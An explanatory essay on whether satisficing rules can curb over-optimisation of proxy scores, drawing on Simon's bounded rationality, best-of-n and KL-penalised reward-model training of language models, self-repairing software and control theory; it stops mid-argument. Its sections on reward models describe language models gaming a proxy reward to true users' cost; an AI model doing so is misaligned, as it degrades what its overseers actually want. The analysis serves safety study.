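# Can satisficing rules limit the over-optimisation of a proxy?

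## What satisficing and proxy over-optimisation are

People and machines often work towards a number that stands in for something harder to measure. A university department wants good research, but significance and originality are hard to score, so it counts publications. At first this helps. If the pressure to publish continues, however, researchers run short of time for work that isn't counted, and they start sending journals slightly different versions of the same paper. The count keeps rising while the research gets worse. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Neth, gives this example along with more familiar ones, such as test scores for education and step counts for health. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

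The department's *true utility* is what it actually values, which it usually cannot measure in full. The publication count is a *proxy*, a measurable score that an agent pursues in place of true utility. *Over-optimisation* is raising the proxy past the point where true utility starts to fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) similarly defines it as the regime in which more proxy reward means strictly less true reward. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a process selects for a high proxy score. A dean applies much more of it by tying salaries to publication counts than by mentioning them once a year.

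An obvious remedy is to optimise the proxy less. The economist Herbert Simon used the term *satisficing* for accepting an option that meets a set standard instead of looking for the best one. Some AI researchers hope that a similar rule can stop an artificial agent from ruining what its proxy was meant to measure.

### Pushing on one of two features

Neth illustrates the problem with a small numerical example, using a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020. In this model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that matters, and the proxy counts only some of the features. Suppose there are two features, happiness x and beauty y, and true utility is x + y. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. Resources are limited, so the agent can reach only those states where 2^x + 2^y is at most 20 and neither feature is below zero. Each extra unit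 of a feature therefore uses twice as much of the budget as the unit before it.

Let an agent start at ⟨3, 3⟩ and raise x as far as it can, giving up beauty only when it has to.

| State ⟨x, y⟩ | Resources used (of 20) | Proxy: x | True utility: x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨3, 3⟩ | 16 | 3 | 6 |
| ⟨3.58, 3⟩ | 20 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| ⟨4, 2⟩ | 20 | 4 | 6 |
| ⟨4.25, 0⟩ | 20 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

The agent begins with 4 spare units of resources. Spending them on happiness (x) takes nothing from beauty (y), so true utility rises along with the proxy. The spare resources run out at ⟨3.58, 3⟩, and any further gain in happiness then reduces beauty. The agent gives up one unit of beauty for 0.42 units of happiness, then two more for only 0.25, because the proxy does not include beauty.

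Neth gives two ways to measure the harm the proxy-maximiser has done. The first compares its final state with the best reachable state, where x and y are both about 3.32 and true utility is 6.64. By this measure, it ends roughly 2.4 short. The second compares its final state with its starting point, ⟨3, 3⟩, which gives a loss of 1.75. An agent can do harm by the first measure but not the second. One that starts at ⟨2, 2⟩, with a true utility of 4, also finishes at 4.25, a slight gain, although it could have stopped at ⟨4, 2⟩ with a true utility of 6. Both agents over-optimise, but only the one that started at ⟨3, 3⟩ would have done better by not acting.

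In this example the proxy omits a feature. Proxies can also fail by giving the right features the wrong weights, or by tracking something that only correlates with what people value. Neth's further results on exactly when a proxy must fail depend on which of these flaws the proxy has and on how low the neglected features can fall.

### Four things that share the name

In the plain sense described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, a satisficer looks through the available options until one meets or exceeds a threshold, called the *aspiration level*. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) drew on psychological research to argue that this level rises in surroundings that offer many good options and falls in harsher ones.

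Satisficing looks promising but a little precarious in Neth's example. An agent that starts at ⟨3, 3⟩ and stops as soon as x reaches 3.5 ends at ⟨3.5, 3⟩, with a true utility of 6.5, close to the best available. If the aspiration level is 4.2 instead, true utility drops to about 4.9 before the agent stops. The rule helps only if someone chooses the level well. It also matters that the agent increases x gradually from its starting point, because an agent that could jump straight to any state with x above 3.5 might land on ⟨4.25, 0⟩, which also satisfies the rule.

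Several different practices are called satisficing or resemble it. The oldest is stopping at the first acceptable option. Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* gives the example of a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers come one at a time, and the seller takes the first of at least $15,000, without waiting to see whether someone would later offer $25,000.

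A different practice in engineering is to follow condition-action rules written in advance. In *Improving Scalability and Reward of Utility-Driven Self-Healing for Large Dynamic Architectures*, Ghahremani, Giese and Vogel (2020) compare two approaches to software that repairs its own failures. One uses static rules, and the other is utility-driven, using a constraint solver to look for the repairs with the highest utility. They propose a scheme that combines rules with utility. A purely rule-based system, such as one with the rule "if this component crashes, restart it", has no aspiration level and no score to increase while it runs. It resembles Simon's satisficer mainly in that it does not look for the best option.

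Machine-learning practitioners often maximise one measure and require the others only to meet a threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. Its builders might maximise accuracy while setting aspiration levels for the rate of false positives and for running time. The agent is still a maximiser, and the thresholds protect only the quantities they cover. In Neth's example, if y had to stay at 3 or above, even an agent that maximised x would end up at ⟨3.58, 3⟩, which is very nearly ideal. But the proxy left out y because nobody could measure it, and enforcing a threshold on y would require measuring it.

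The remaining practice is to limit how hard an agent optimises its proxy, without setting a score that counts as good enough. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) treat optimisation pressure as adjustable. In their model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a typical proxy causes catastrophe, but there is at least one proxy for which an agent under tight enough constraints improves on the present state of affairs. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that optimisation should be limited on principle, because developers of general-purpose AI cannot know beforehand how much is too much.

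An objection to one of these practices may not apply to another. The worry that an agent might choose a bizarre option that happens to meet the threshold applies to stopping rules, but hardly at all to a program that can only restart crashed components. That program, however, can't handle failures its author didn't imagine. A limit on optimisation pressure restrains an agent even on goals nobody thought to list, which thresholds on side measures cannot do, but it also restrains useful effort.

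### Reward models, best-of-n and KL divergence

Much of the evidence on over-optimisation comes from language models, programs that assign probabilities to possible stretches of text and write by sampling from them. Developers want helpful and truthful responses and have no formula for either. So they show people pairs of responses, record which one each person prefers, and fit a second network, the *reward model*, to those judgements. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, links scores to choices:

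probability that a person prefers response a to response b = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response about a 73 per cent chance. Once fitted, the reward model can score responses that no person has read. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The reward model is the proxy here. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), points out that the proxy can also be another AI system acting as judge, or an automatic check such as a unit test for code, and that each of these leaves out part of what developers want.

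Developers rarely let this loop run unrestrained. As Wang and colleagues set it out, the standard training objective is

average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model

where the reference model is normally the language model as it stood before this stage of training. *KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To compute it, take each possible response, find the logarithm of the ratio between its new probability and its old one, and average these logarithms using the new probabilities. The result is zero if nothing has changed. It grows large when the new model often produces things the old one almost never did. The number β sets the price of moving away, so a high β keeps the model close to its old behaviour and a low β lets it chase reward.

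*Best-of-n* is a simpler way to apply pressure, and it requires no retraining. A developer draws n responses from the model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Aouad and colleagues use the conventional formula for the resulting KL divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. The divergence grows slowly with n, from 0.19 for two responses to about 8 for 8,192, the largest number in their experiments.

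*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a toy case of how this kind of selection can go wrong. A model has three possible responses to a prompt. It gives each of two ordinary ones 49 per cent of the time and an odd one 2 per cent of the time. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward mixes true acceptability with a spurious feature on which the odd response scores very highly, so their rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. In ordinary use this is a decent proxy, because it ranks the two common responses correctly and the one it overrates rarely appears. Best-of-n makes the odd response appear more often, because it has the highest reward.

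| n | Average proxy score | Average true acceptability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 1.14 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 3.10 |

(The divergences fall below the formula's values because the formula assumes that responses practically never repeat, and with three responses they repeat constantly.)

With four draws, selection mostly filters out the mediocre response. With a hundred, the odd response appears at least once 87 per cent of the time and is selected whenever it appears. By twenty draws, the user would already be better off with no selection. The proxy column doesn't show this harm, because the proxy score improves at every step. A developer who could see the acceptability column would stop at four draws, but wouldn't need a proxy in the first place.

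Real reward models behave in a broadly similar way. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed reward model in place of human judgement and trained proxies on its labels. According to Aouad and colleagues' summary, true reward first rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, then declined beyond some point.

### What Simon's argument leaves open

Simon recommended satisficing for other reasons. In his Nobel lecture, he listed limits on people's knowledge and ability to calculate: they do not know all their options, cannot be sure of outside events and cannot work out the consequences of their actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes his earlier remark that people satisfice "because they have not the wits to maximize".

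For the person selling the house, $25,000 really is better than $16,000, and the only question is whether the higher offer is worth the wait and the trouble of estimating its chances. Satisficing gives up some value to save that effort. When a proxy is over-optimised, however, a higher score can mean a worse outcome, and an agent with unlimited time and perfect foresight would only reach that outcome more reliably. More computing power therefore weakens Simon's reason for satisficing but strengthens the reason for wanting a safeguard.

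The separation is not quite clean. Simon's 1955 paper lists several limits on real agents, and one is that they have no set of weights for comparing their several goals. That is close to saying that they cannot write down their true utility. Alongside satisficing, his lecture lists another way to make hard decisions manageable, which is to replace an abstract goal with tangible subgoals whose achievement people can observe and measure. Such a subgoal is a proxy. Simon had met the difficulty in Milwaukee in the 1930s, where two agencies ran the city's playgrounds together and could not agree on how to divide the money. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green space to maintain, and the recreation administrator saw it as a place for supervised play. Nobody could compute the overall goal, so each had sensibly settled on a part of it.

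So bounded rationality can be a source of the problem as well as of the proposed solution, and Simon's case for satisficing does not establish that it protects against a goal that is wrong as written. To establish that, its defenders have to show that the options an agent chooses under a threshold, a fixed rule or a limit on pressure have higher true utility than the option a maximiser would have chosen, even for proxies whose faults nobody has yet found.

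## The case for satisficing under uncertainty

Simon argued for satisficing because agents usually know little, so it matters how much knowledge satisficing itself requires. In 1955 he compared it with textbook rationality. A textbook agent lists its possible actions, works out the possible outcomes of each, values every outcome and then chooses. If it knows the probabilities, it takes the action with the highest average value. If it doesn't, it can use the *max-min rule* and take the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Either way, the agent must compare any outcome with any other, and it cannot allow for consequences it failed to foresee. Simon knew of no evidence that people make such calculations when a choice is at all complex.

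### Looking for a good move

Simon first replaced the scale of values with two grades, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. The agent picks out a set of satisfactory outcomes, then searches for an action that can lead only to outcomes in that set. If it examines actions one by one, it takes the first that qualifies.

Simon thought that chess players often choose moves this way. At move 20, White might have in mind some clearly won positions around move 30. White finds a move that leads to one of them if Black cooperates, then checks Black's other replies. If one of those replies spoils the win, White can try another move. White never has to compare the winning positions with each other. Simon tried the procedure on two middle-game positions and needed to examine fewer than 100 of the about 10^24 legal sequences that eight moves by each side allow.

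This rule is stricter than the everyday idea of "good enough". A move that wins against nine replies but loses to the tenth does not qualify. An agent that followed the rule exactly would have some protection against gambles, but only against outcomes it had thought of.

The same approach works for an agent with several goals. Someone comparing jobs can set minimums for salary, climate and how pleasant the work is, and accept a job that meets all three. They don't need to decide how much salary a better climate is worth, so there are no weights to get wrong, though each minimum can still be badly chosen.

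The rule described so far doesn't guarantee that any action will qualify, or that only one will. Simon relied on the aspiration level adjusting over time until a few options pass. When no option passes, a persistent agent may widen its search before it lowers its aspiration level.

In an appendix, Simon worked out the best acceptance price for his house seller. On any given day, it equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing that day's offers and setting the best acceptance prices from then on. But to compute it, the seller needs almost complete knowledge of the probabilities of future offers. Simon expected real sellers to start with a high acceptance price and adjust it as they saw what offers came in.

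An agent that is very good at searching easily finds options that score highly on a proxy, so Simon's adjustment keeps raising its aspiration level, possibly past the point where true utility starts to fall. The adjustment suits an agent that wants as much as its circumstances allow, but a safeguard against over-optimisation would need a fixed level, or one that responds to something other than the proxy score.

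### An organism with no utility function

In his 1956 paper *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, Simon looked for the simplest set of choices with which an organism could survive. His autobiography, *Models of My Life*, retells the paper's model as a story about Hugo, who lives alone in a castle of countless rooms. Four or five glass doors lead onward from each room, and he cannot go back through them. A few rooms contain a meal. When Hugo is hungry, he looks through the doors, which let him see five or six rooms ahead. If he sees a meal, he walks to it; otherwise, he goes through one of the doors and looks again.

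The model behind the story has four quantities:

- p, the share of rooms that contain food
- d, the number of doors leading onward from each room
- v, the number of rooms ahead that the organism can see
- H, the number of moves it can make after a meal before it starves

Each move brings d^v new rooms into view, the ones exactly v steps away. The chance that none of them contains food is (1 − p)^(d^v). The organism needs v moves to reach food once it has seen it, so it must see some within H − v moves. This gives

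probability of starving before the next meal = (1 − p)^((H − v) × d^v)

Suppose one room in a thousand has food, each room has four doors and the organism can last 60 moves. If it sees two rooms ahead, it has a 40 per cent chance of starving before its next meal. Seeing three rooms ahead cuts the risk to 2.6 per cent, and seeing four cuts it to less than one in a million. Doubling its endurance to 120 moves helps much less, leaving a 15 per cent risk if it sees only two rooms ahead. *Simon’s satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a simulation loosely based on the 1956 paper, also shows that sight is important where food is rare.

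This organism has no utility function. It does not rank meals or plan the best route through the castle. If it needs water as well as food, it can look for whichever is running low, and it never has to weigh one against the other as long as its stores last.

Hugo's diary shows that he spends about three hours a day looking for food and two eating it, which leaves him ten hours after sleep for wandering and daydreaming. A cleverer search would gain him little. Later he develops a taste for white French bread, then for ripe olives, and his searches get longer.

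However, the rule's success depends on how common food is in the castle. If food becomes ten times rarer, the organism that sees three rooms ahead starves 69 per cent of the time. It also helps that hunger can be satisfied. Hugo walks straight through a dining room when he isn't hungry, whereas an agent maximising a proxy score always seeks a higher score.

### Optimising in a simplified world

Simon later used the word satisficing more broadly. In his Nobel lecture, he said decision makers can satisfice in either of two ways. They can simplify their picture of the world and work out the best choice within it, or they can keep a more realistic picture and settle for a choice that is good enough. He thought neither approach was better in general. His own work on production scheduling took the first approach.

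Under this definition, an agent that maximises a proxy is satisficing. For example, a university department that maximises its publication count has found the best policy for a world in which only publications matter. We therefore cannot use this broad definition to distinguish a safe agent from a dangerous one.

Simon's remark also does not clearly favour putting a threshold on the proxy. Simon gave up the optimum in order to keep more of the real world in the model. An agent that accepts any output scoring above 0.8 gives up the optimum but still relies on a simplified model. For example, a threshold on a publication count still leaves out the quality of the research. Any case for a threshold on the proxy therefore has to rest on the lower optimisation pressure.

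### Known odds and incomplete lists

The modern defence of satisficing is more careful about when it should work. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, a survey of more than sixty years of research, argue that this depends on what the agent doesn't know. They say an agent faces *risk* when it knows all the options, possible outcomes and probabilities, *ambiguity* when it knows all the options and outcomes but not the probabilities, and *uncertainty* when it doesn't know all the options or outcomes. Their example of uncertainty comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who held that even planning a picnic lies outside expected utility theory, because things can happen that nobody could have listed beforehand. In chess, by contrast, the players know all the rules, but there are about 10^120 possible games, too many for any mind or machine to search.

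Under risk, satisficing can at best match optimisation, and sometimes it does. In the *secretary problem*, an employer sees candidates in random order, must accept or reject each on the spot, and wants the best chance of hiring the best one. The optimal strategy is to reject the first 37 per cent and then accept the first candidate who beats all of them, so the best of the early candidates serves as an aspiration level.

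Under uncertainty, nobody can compute the best action, so Artinger and colleagues recommend testing strategies against each other on new cases. They call a strategy *ecologically rational* to the degree that it suits its environment, as measured by, for example, profit or predictive accuracy. They report that simple rules often do surprisingly well in these tests and sometimes beat highly complex strategies.

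Their survey describes a 2016 study of the online used-car market by Artinger and Gigerenzer. Nearly all the dealers priced cars much as Simon's house seller would. They started with a high price, held it for a fixed period, then cut it, usually by a set amount, and repeated this until the car sold. A standard equilibrium model fitted the average and spread of prices across the market, but only this aspiration rule correctly predicted how dealers changed their prices over time. It also explained the "cheap twin paradox", in which two almost identical cars at the same dealership have different prices because one has been there longer. Dealers adapted the rule to local conditions, cutting prices sooner in densely populated areas with many competitors, where a car that doesn't sell quickly is probably too expensive.

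This is good evidence that the rule describes what dealers do, but weaker evidence that it works well for them. Dealers can all share a habit, and tune it sensibly, even if another would be more profitable. Aspiration levels can also reduce earnings. Camerer and colleagues suggested in 1997 that taxi drivers stop work once they reach a daily income target. If they do, and if they can tell when a day will be busy, they go home too early on the days when they could earn most.

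A misspecified proxy looks like a case of uncertainty in this strong sense, because designers who could list every way a score might mislead would simply write a better one. That is probably the best reason to expect the defence to apply to proxies. But a dealer who asks too much for a car soon learns from the lack of sales to lower the aspiration level. An agent that learns only from its proxy gets no such correction from real outcomes, and anyone who wants to test its stopping rule against a maximiser needs some other way to measure success.

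### Robust satisficing

Simon once gave students and friends a problem in which one option offered either a very large profit or ruin, and nobody could work out the odds. They were extremely reluctant to stick to the options he had given them and tried to invent new ones that depended less on the uncertain event.

Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision*, turn a similar instinct into a rule called *robust satisficing*. The agent first decides what outcome would be good enough, then picks the option that achieves it under the widest range of circumstances. They propose this as a norm for choices where probabilities cannot be meaningfully specified.

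Suppose a farmer has to choose between two crops and has no idea how long the next drought will be. Crop A earns 100 in a normal year and loses 5 for each week of drought. Crop B earns 70 and loses 1 a week. If the farmer needs 50 to keep the farm, A earns enough in droughts of up to 10 weeks and B in droughts of up to 20, so the farmer plants B. If the farmer needs 80, B falls short even without a drought, while A earns enough in droughts of up to 4 weeks, so the farmer plants A.

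The same reasoning could apply to a proxy, with error in the proxy replacing the drought. An agent would choose an option that would still be acceptable if the score were badly wrong, rather than the option with the highest score. This is closer to the problem of over-optimisation than anything in Simon's original model, because it allows for the possibility that the measure itself might be wrong.

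One objection is that the rule still maximises. The farmer stops caring about income above 50 but wants as much robustness as possible, and has to compare every crop to get it. This matters less than it may seem, because the farmer is maximising a margin for error. But the margin is only as good as the farmer's description of what could go wrong. A farmer who prepares for drought and gets locusts may have chosen the wrong crop. Similarly, an agent that maximises robustness against the listed faults of a proxy can be exposed to an unlisted one.

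Robust satisficing also resembles the max-min rule. To apply max-min here, the farmer would set a limit on the length of the drought and choose the crop with the higher income at that limit. With a limit of 15 weeks, the farmer would choose B, which earns 55 to A's 25. With a limit of 5 weeks, the farmer would choose A, which earns 75 to B's 65. Robust satisficing instead sets a required income and chooses the crop that can still earn it in the longest drought. In this example, each rule can reproduce the other's choice with a suitable setting. The advantage of robust satisficing is mostly convenience, because a farmer may know what income the farm needs without knowing how bad a drought could get.

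The farmer may also be using probabilities without admitting it. A crop that survives 20 weeks of drought offers a better guarantee than one that survives 10, whatever the odds of drought. But comparing a crop that survives drought with one that survives frost requires some view of whether drought or frost is more likely, or an arbitrary measure of which set of circumstances is "wider".

### Whether satisficing is just optimal search

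Many economists think that the dispute rests on a misunderstanding. In *Herbert Simon's Silent Revolution*, Callebaut (2007) repeats a "hallway syllogism" that Jonathan Bendor set down in order to reject it. According to this syllogism, bounded rationality amounts to satisficing, satisficing is search with the costs of computation included, and bounded rationality is therefore a small adjustment to the theory of optimal search. George Stigler had developed such a theory in 1961, using the example of someone buying a second-hand car, who should keep looking until the cost of looking again equals the expected return.

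The argument is easy to put into numbers. Suppose an agent draws options one at a time, each with a random score X, pays a fixed cost for each draw and can keep the best option so far. If that option scores c, another draw gains X − c when X is higher and nothing otherwise. The average gain is therefore E[max(X − c, 0)], where E stands for the average over possible draws. This gain shrinks as c rises, so the agent should stop once its best score reaches the level at which

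cost per draw = E[max(X − c, 0)]

For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is (1 − c)²/2. If each draw deducts 0.02 from the agent's score, then (1 − c)² = 0.04 and c = 0.8. The agent takes five draws on average, so it loses 0.1 to the search and ends with an average score of 0.9 before deductions. It is maximising its score minus these deductions, but it behaves exactly like a satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.8.

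If satisficing is only this, it is a poor safeguard. When each draw reduces the agent's payoff by 0.0002, the threshold rises to 0.98, and if draws didn't reduce the payoff at all, the agent would never accept less than a perfect score.

Simon accepted the mathematics. He said in his Nobel lecture that he had shown the same equivalence in 1956, using the sale of a house, and that adjustable aspiration levels might in the long run lead to the same choices as optimal search. But he objected that the agent would have to estimate the costs and returns of searching in a situation that was already too complex for it.

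Taken further, the objection leads to a regress. To calculate c, the agent has to know how scores are distributed. It can find out by sampling, but sampling uses resources, so it must decide how long to sample. That depends on how much the extra knowledge is worth, which it would also have to estimate, using more resources. At some point the agent has to stop calculating and adopt a standard that it has not shown to be optimal.

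The regress shows that nobody optimises at every level, but it doesn't show whether a rough standard performs well. In this example, a rough standard does little harm as long as the scores are accurate. An agent that overestimates the cost of a draw fourfold sets its threshold at 0.6, and one that underestimates it fourfold sets it at 0.9. After subtracting the true cost of 0.02 per draw, both end up with 0.75, compared with 0.80 for an agent that gets the cost right.

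Now suppose that the score is a proxy with one fault: options that score above 0.95 are actually worth nothing.

| Cost per draw the agent assumes | Threshold | Average number of draws | Net value if all scores are accurate | Net value if options above 0.95 are worthless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.26 |

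The agent that overestimates the cost now does best, but only by luck. The agent that calculated its threshold correctly gets almost a third less than it expected, because it can't detect the fault from either the cost of a draw or the distribution of scores.

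## The engineering case for fixed rules

Engineers who build software that repairs and tunes itself have compared fixed rules with optimisation for more than twenty years, mostly on practical grounds such as speed. Control theorists, who design the systems that steer aircraft and run chemical plants, have also studied how a controller that is optimal in theory can fail on a real machine.

### How software adapts itself

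In 2001 IBM began a research programme on computer systems that manage themselves, because it expected ordinary systems to become too complex for people to run. It proposed a standard loop, which Huebscher and McCann (2008) describe in a survey of the field. The software *monitors* a system through sensors that record measurements such as response times and memory use. It *analyses* these readings for problems, *plans* a change, and *executes* it, for instance by starting another server. All four steps draw on shared knowledge, which often includes a model of the system. The software can try a change on the model first, but the model lags behind events, so an overload may have passed by the time the software has a plan to relieve it.

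Someone has to tell the planning step what to do. In 2004 Jeffrey Kephart and William Walsh of IBM distinguished three kinds of policy for this, which Huebscher and McCann illustrate with web servers:

- An *action rule* names a condition and a response. If 95 per cent of web servers take more than two seconds to respond, and spare machines are available, add servers.
- A *goal* describes acceptable states and leaves the method to the system. Keep the web server's response time under two seconds and the application server's under one.
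- A *utility function* gives every combination of response times a number, and the system looks for the highest number it can reach.

A goal policy is very close to Simon's division of outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. In *Utility Functions in Autonomic Systems*, Walsh, Tesauro and colleagues criticise goal policies because the system settles in any acceptable state it can reach, "with no drive towards further improvement". That is an advantage for anyone worried about over-optimisation. But when resources run short and the system can't meet both targets, a goal policy gives it no way to tell a slight failure from a disastrous one.

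Utility functions solve that problem. In *Research Challenges of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart (2005) thought the future lay with goals and utility functions, but warned that people find utility functions awkward to specify. He also pointed out that high-level policies have more influence over a system than low-level controls, so mistakes in them matter more.

### One failure in an online shop

Ghahremani and colleagues tested their repair software on a simulated marketplace in which each shop has 18 components, such as one for logging in and one for sellers' reputations. A working component adds to the shop's utility score by an amount equal to

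criticality × reliability × connectivity

where connectivity is the number of links to other components. A component that throws five or more exceptions (errors that interrupt a program) loses its contribution.

Suppose the login component has a criticality of 10, a reliability of 0.8 and three links, so it contributes 24. It then throws its fifth exception. Under the rule "if a component throws five exceptions, restart it", the software restarts the component without evaluating other repairs, whereas a utility search compares the possible repairs.

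| Repair | Time taken | Contribution afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the component | 2 seconds | 24 |
| Redeploy the component | 5 seconds | 24 |
| Switch to an outside login service with reliability 0.95 | 10 seconds | 28.5 |

The search selects the outside service. Switching takes longer than restarting, but after 53 seconds the shop has accumulated more utility than it would have with a restart.

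Suppose many customers would rather abandon a purchase than log in through another company. The function has no term for this, so the search still makes the switch in every shop where the login component fails. Ghahremani and colleagues warn more generally that an optimiser maximises "the utility function and not the real utility of the system". They give this as a reason to define the function carefully, and they then optimise it.

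Whoever wrote the restart rule may not have thought about customers' distrust either. The rule avoids the problem because it restores an arrangement that customers had already accepted. A fixed rule that replaced faulty components with outside services would do the same harm as the search.

Ghahremani and colleagues' scheme has some of the same protection. It scores the possible repairs, but it can choose only from a short list of them and acts only after a failure. It stops once it has repaired every failure, whereas software that keeps tuning a healthy system has no natural stopping point. The scoring formula would reward pointless extra links between healthy components, but the scheme has no repair that adds them.

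### Readable, fast and open to checking

Ghahremani and colleagues credit rules with readability, elegance and efficient processing. If each of a shop's 18 components comes in three versions, an exhaustive search has to consider about 387 million combinations, while a rule engine only has to check which conditions hold. But their scheme optimises without this search. It assumes that repairs don't affect each other's value, so it can score each repair separately and still find the best set.

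For safety, the more interesting advantage is that engineers can check rules before the system runs. Ghahremani (2023) notes in *Incremental Self-Adaptation of Dynamic Architectures Attaining Optimality and Scalability* that individual rules support early verification. An engineer can read a list of twenty rules and see every kind of action the software could take. This is true even if the designers have misunderstood what the users want.

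Checking how rules work together is harder. Huebscher and McCann describe a web server and an application server whose rules both call for more machines when there aren't enough for both. Such conflicts sometimes appear only while the system is running, and a person may then have to settle them.

Engineers also admit that rules often produce decisions that are merely satisfactory. Ghahremani says this is because rules typically depend on assumptions made at design time. For example, if a login component fails because its settings are corrupt, a rule that restarts it will only bring the failure back. Kephart gives the example of a rule to update the operating system every four months. Such a rule is harder to program than it sounds because administrators have good reasons to delay an update, such as incompatible software or a system too busy to take offline. In simulations by Ghahremani and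 colleagues, fixed rules produced less utility over time than the combined scheme.

### An optimum with no guaranteed margin

In control theory, a *regulator* keeps a machine, the *plant*, close to a desired state. To design an optimal one, an engineer models the plant, defines a penalty that adds up squared deviations and squared control effort, and computes the regulator with the lowest penalty. For the standard linear model, an optimal regulator that can measure the plant's full state has a safety margin. It keeps the plant stable as long as the actuator, the part that acts on the plant, is more than half as strong as the model assumes.

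Sensors usually measure only part of the state, and with some noise. Engineers therefore add a Kalman filter, which uses the model and the measurements to estimate the rest. The filter is the best estimator for the model, and the filter and regulator together are the best controller for it. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that the safety margin is no longer guaranteed once the filter is added.

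Doyle proved this with a small example that has two state variables, one sensor and one actuator. Let m be the actuator's real strength divided by its strength in the model. The designer chooses q, the penalty on deviations relative to control effort, and the model includes random disturbances of intensity σ. The system can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(f × d), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

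| q and σ (both set to) | Excess actuator strength that makes the system unstable |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% |
| 100 | 0.67% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% |

With q and σ both at 1, the system also becomes unstable if the actuator is about 8 per cent weaker than modelled. The filter uses the model to predict the effect of each push, and large values of f and d magnify any difference between the predicted effect and the real one. Penalising deviations more heavily improves performance in the model but reduces the real system's stability margin.

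A cruder controller, which pushes back by the measured deviation plus four times its rate of change, does better here. It stabilises the same plant at any actuator strength above half the modelled value, but it passes more sensor noise on to the actuator.

Doyle's result means that optimality alone doesn't guarantee that a regulator is robust, so engineers have to test the margin of each design. He also suggested widening the margin by designing the filter for extra noise that doesn't exist, which makes the filter less than optimal.

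### The dead zone

An *adaptive* controller adjusts its own settings as it runs, which gives it another way to go wrong. In one example, a plant's deviation x grows by itself at x per second, and a steady disturbance adds another 0.5 per second. The controller pushes back at k × x per second, where k is its gain, and raises k at x² per second. As k rises, the deviation shrinks to about 0.5/(k − 1).

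The error never shrinks to zero, however, so the gain k keeps rising and reaches 31 after about ten hours. A high gain does no harm in the model, but the model leaves out any delay in the actuator. If the real actuator responds a twentieth of a second late, the system becomes unstable at a gain of about 31. Random noise can also make k rise, because the rule squares the error, so errors in either direction increase k.

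The standard remedy is a *dead zone*, a range of small errors within which the controller leaves its settings unchanged. If it stops adjusting them whenever the deviation is 0.1 or less, k stops drifting and settles at about 6 within three minutes. The controller still counteracts deviations, but a deviation of about 0.1 remains permanently.

The controller satisfices as a safeguard rather than to save effort. It stops adjusting once the error falls below a set bound, because an error that small mostly reflects the disturbance, and further adjustment would make the system worse. But the bound has to suit the disturbance. With a bound of 0.01, k would rise to 51 before adjustment stopped, and the system would already be unstable by then.

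### Keeping every action worth its cost

A dead zone determines when adjustment should stop, while *satisficing control* is a broader theory of which actions a controller may take at all. Goodrich, Stirling and Frost point out in *A Theory of Satisficing Decisions and Control* (1998) that optimal control depends on a global view of the system, which may be of limited value when the system's overall behaviour is hard to characterise. Their *Model Predictive Satisficing Fuzzy Logic Control* (1999) describes a controller that uses a model to look a limited way ahead and considers the gains and losses of each action.

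The basic rule is simple. In the version given by Goodrich, Stirling and Boer (1999), in *Satisficing Revisited*, each action has one score for its benefit and another for its cost, and an action is acceptable if

benefit ≥ b × cost

where b sets how strict the test is. The cost represents what the agent could expect to gain by rejecting the action. If that is the same for every action, the rule reduces to Simon's aspiration level.

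Their example is a driver who stays behind a slow car on a nearly empty road. Let following have a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.4, overtaking 0.8 and 0.3, and tailgating 0.65 and 0.9. With b at 1, following and overtaking are acceptable because their benefits exceed their costs, and tailgating isn't. Overtaking is better than following on both measures, but the driver doesn't have to overtake. The driver has to do something else only when following fails the test, perhaps because the car ahead slows down and the cost of staying behind it rises above 0.6.

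An agent that works this way tends to continue its current behaviour, which limits how far it goes in search of a high score. It has less protection against a faulty score. For example, if an error raises the benefit of tailgating to 0.95, tailgating becomes acceptable too. The rule also permits any acceptable action, and a designer who tells the agent to choose the one with the highest benefit brings back much of the original problem.

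### The optimisers' reply

Defenders of optimisation can accept Doyle's result but blame how the engineers posed the problem. The engineers asked for the best controller for a single exact model, and optimisation found it. In *robust control*, the designer instead specifies a range of possible plants and optimises over the whole range, often by choosing the controller that performs best in the worst case.

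In a heating system, for example, the controller measures the temperature error each minute and sets a correction of k times that error, but the heater delivers m times that correction. Each step multiplies the size of the error by |1 − m × k|, so the error grows if this factor is above 1.

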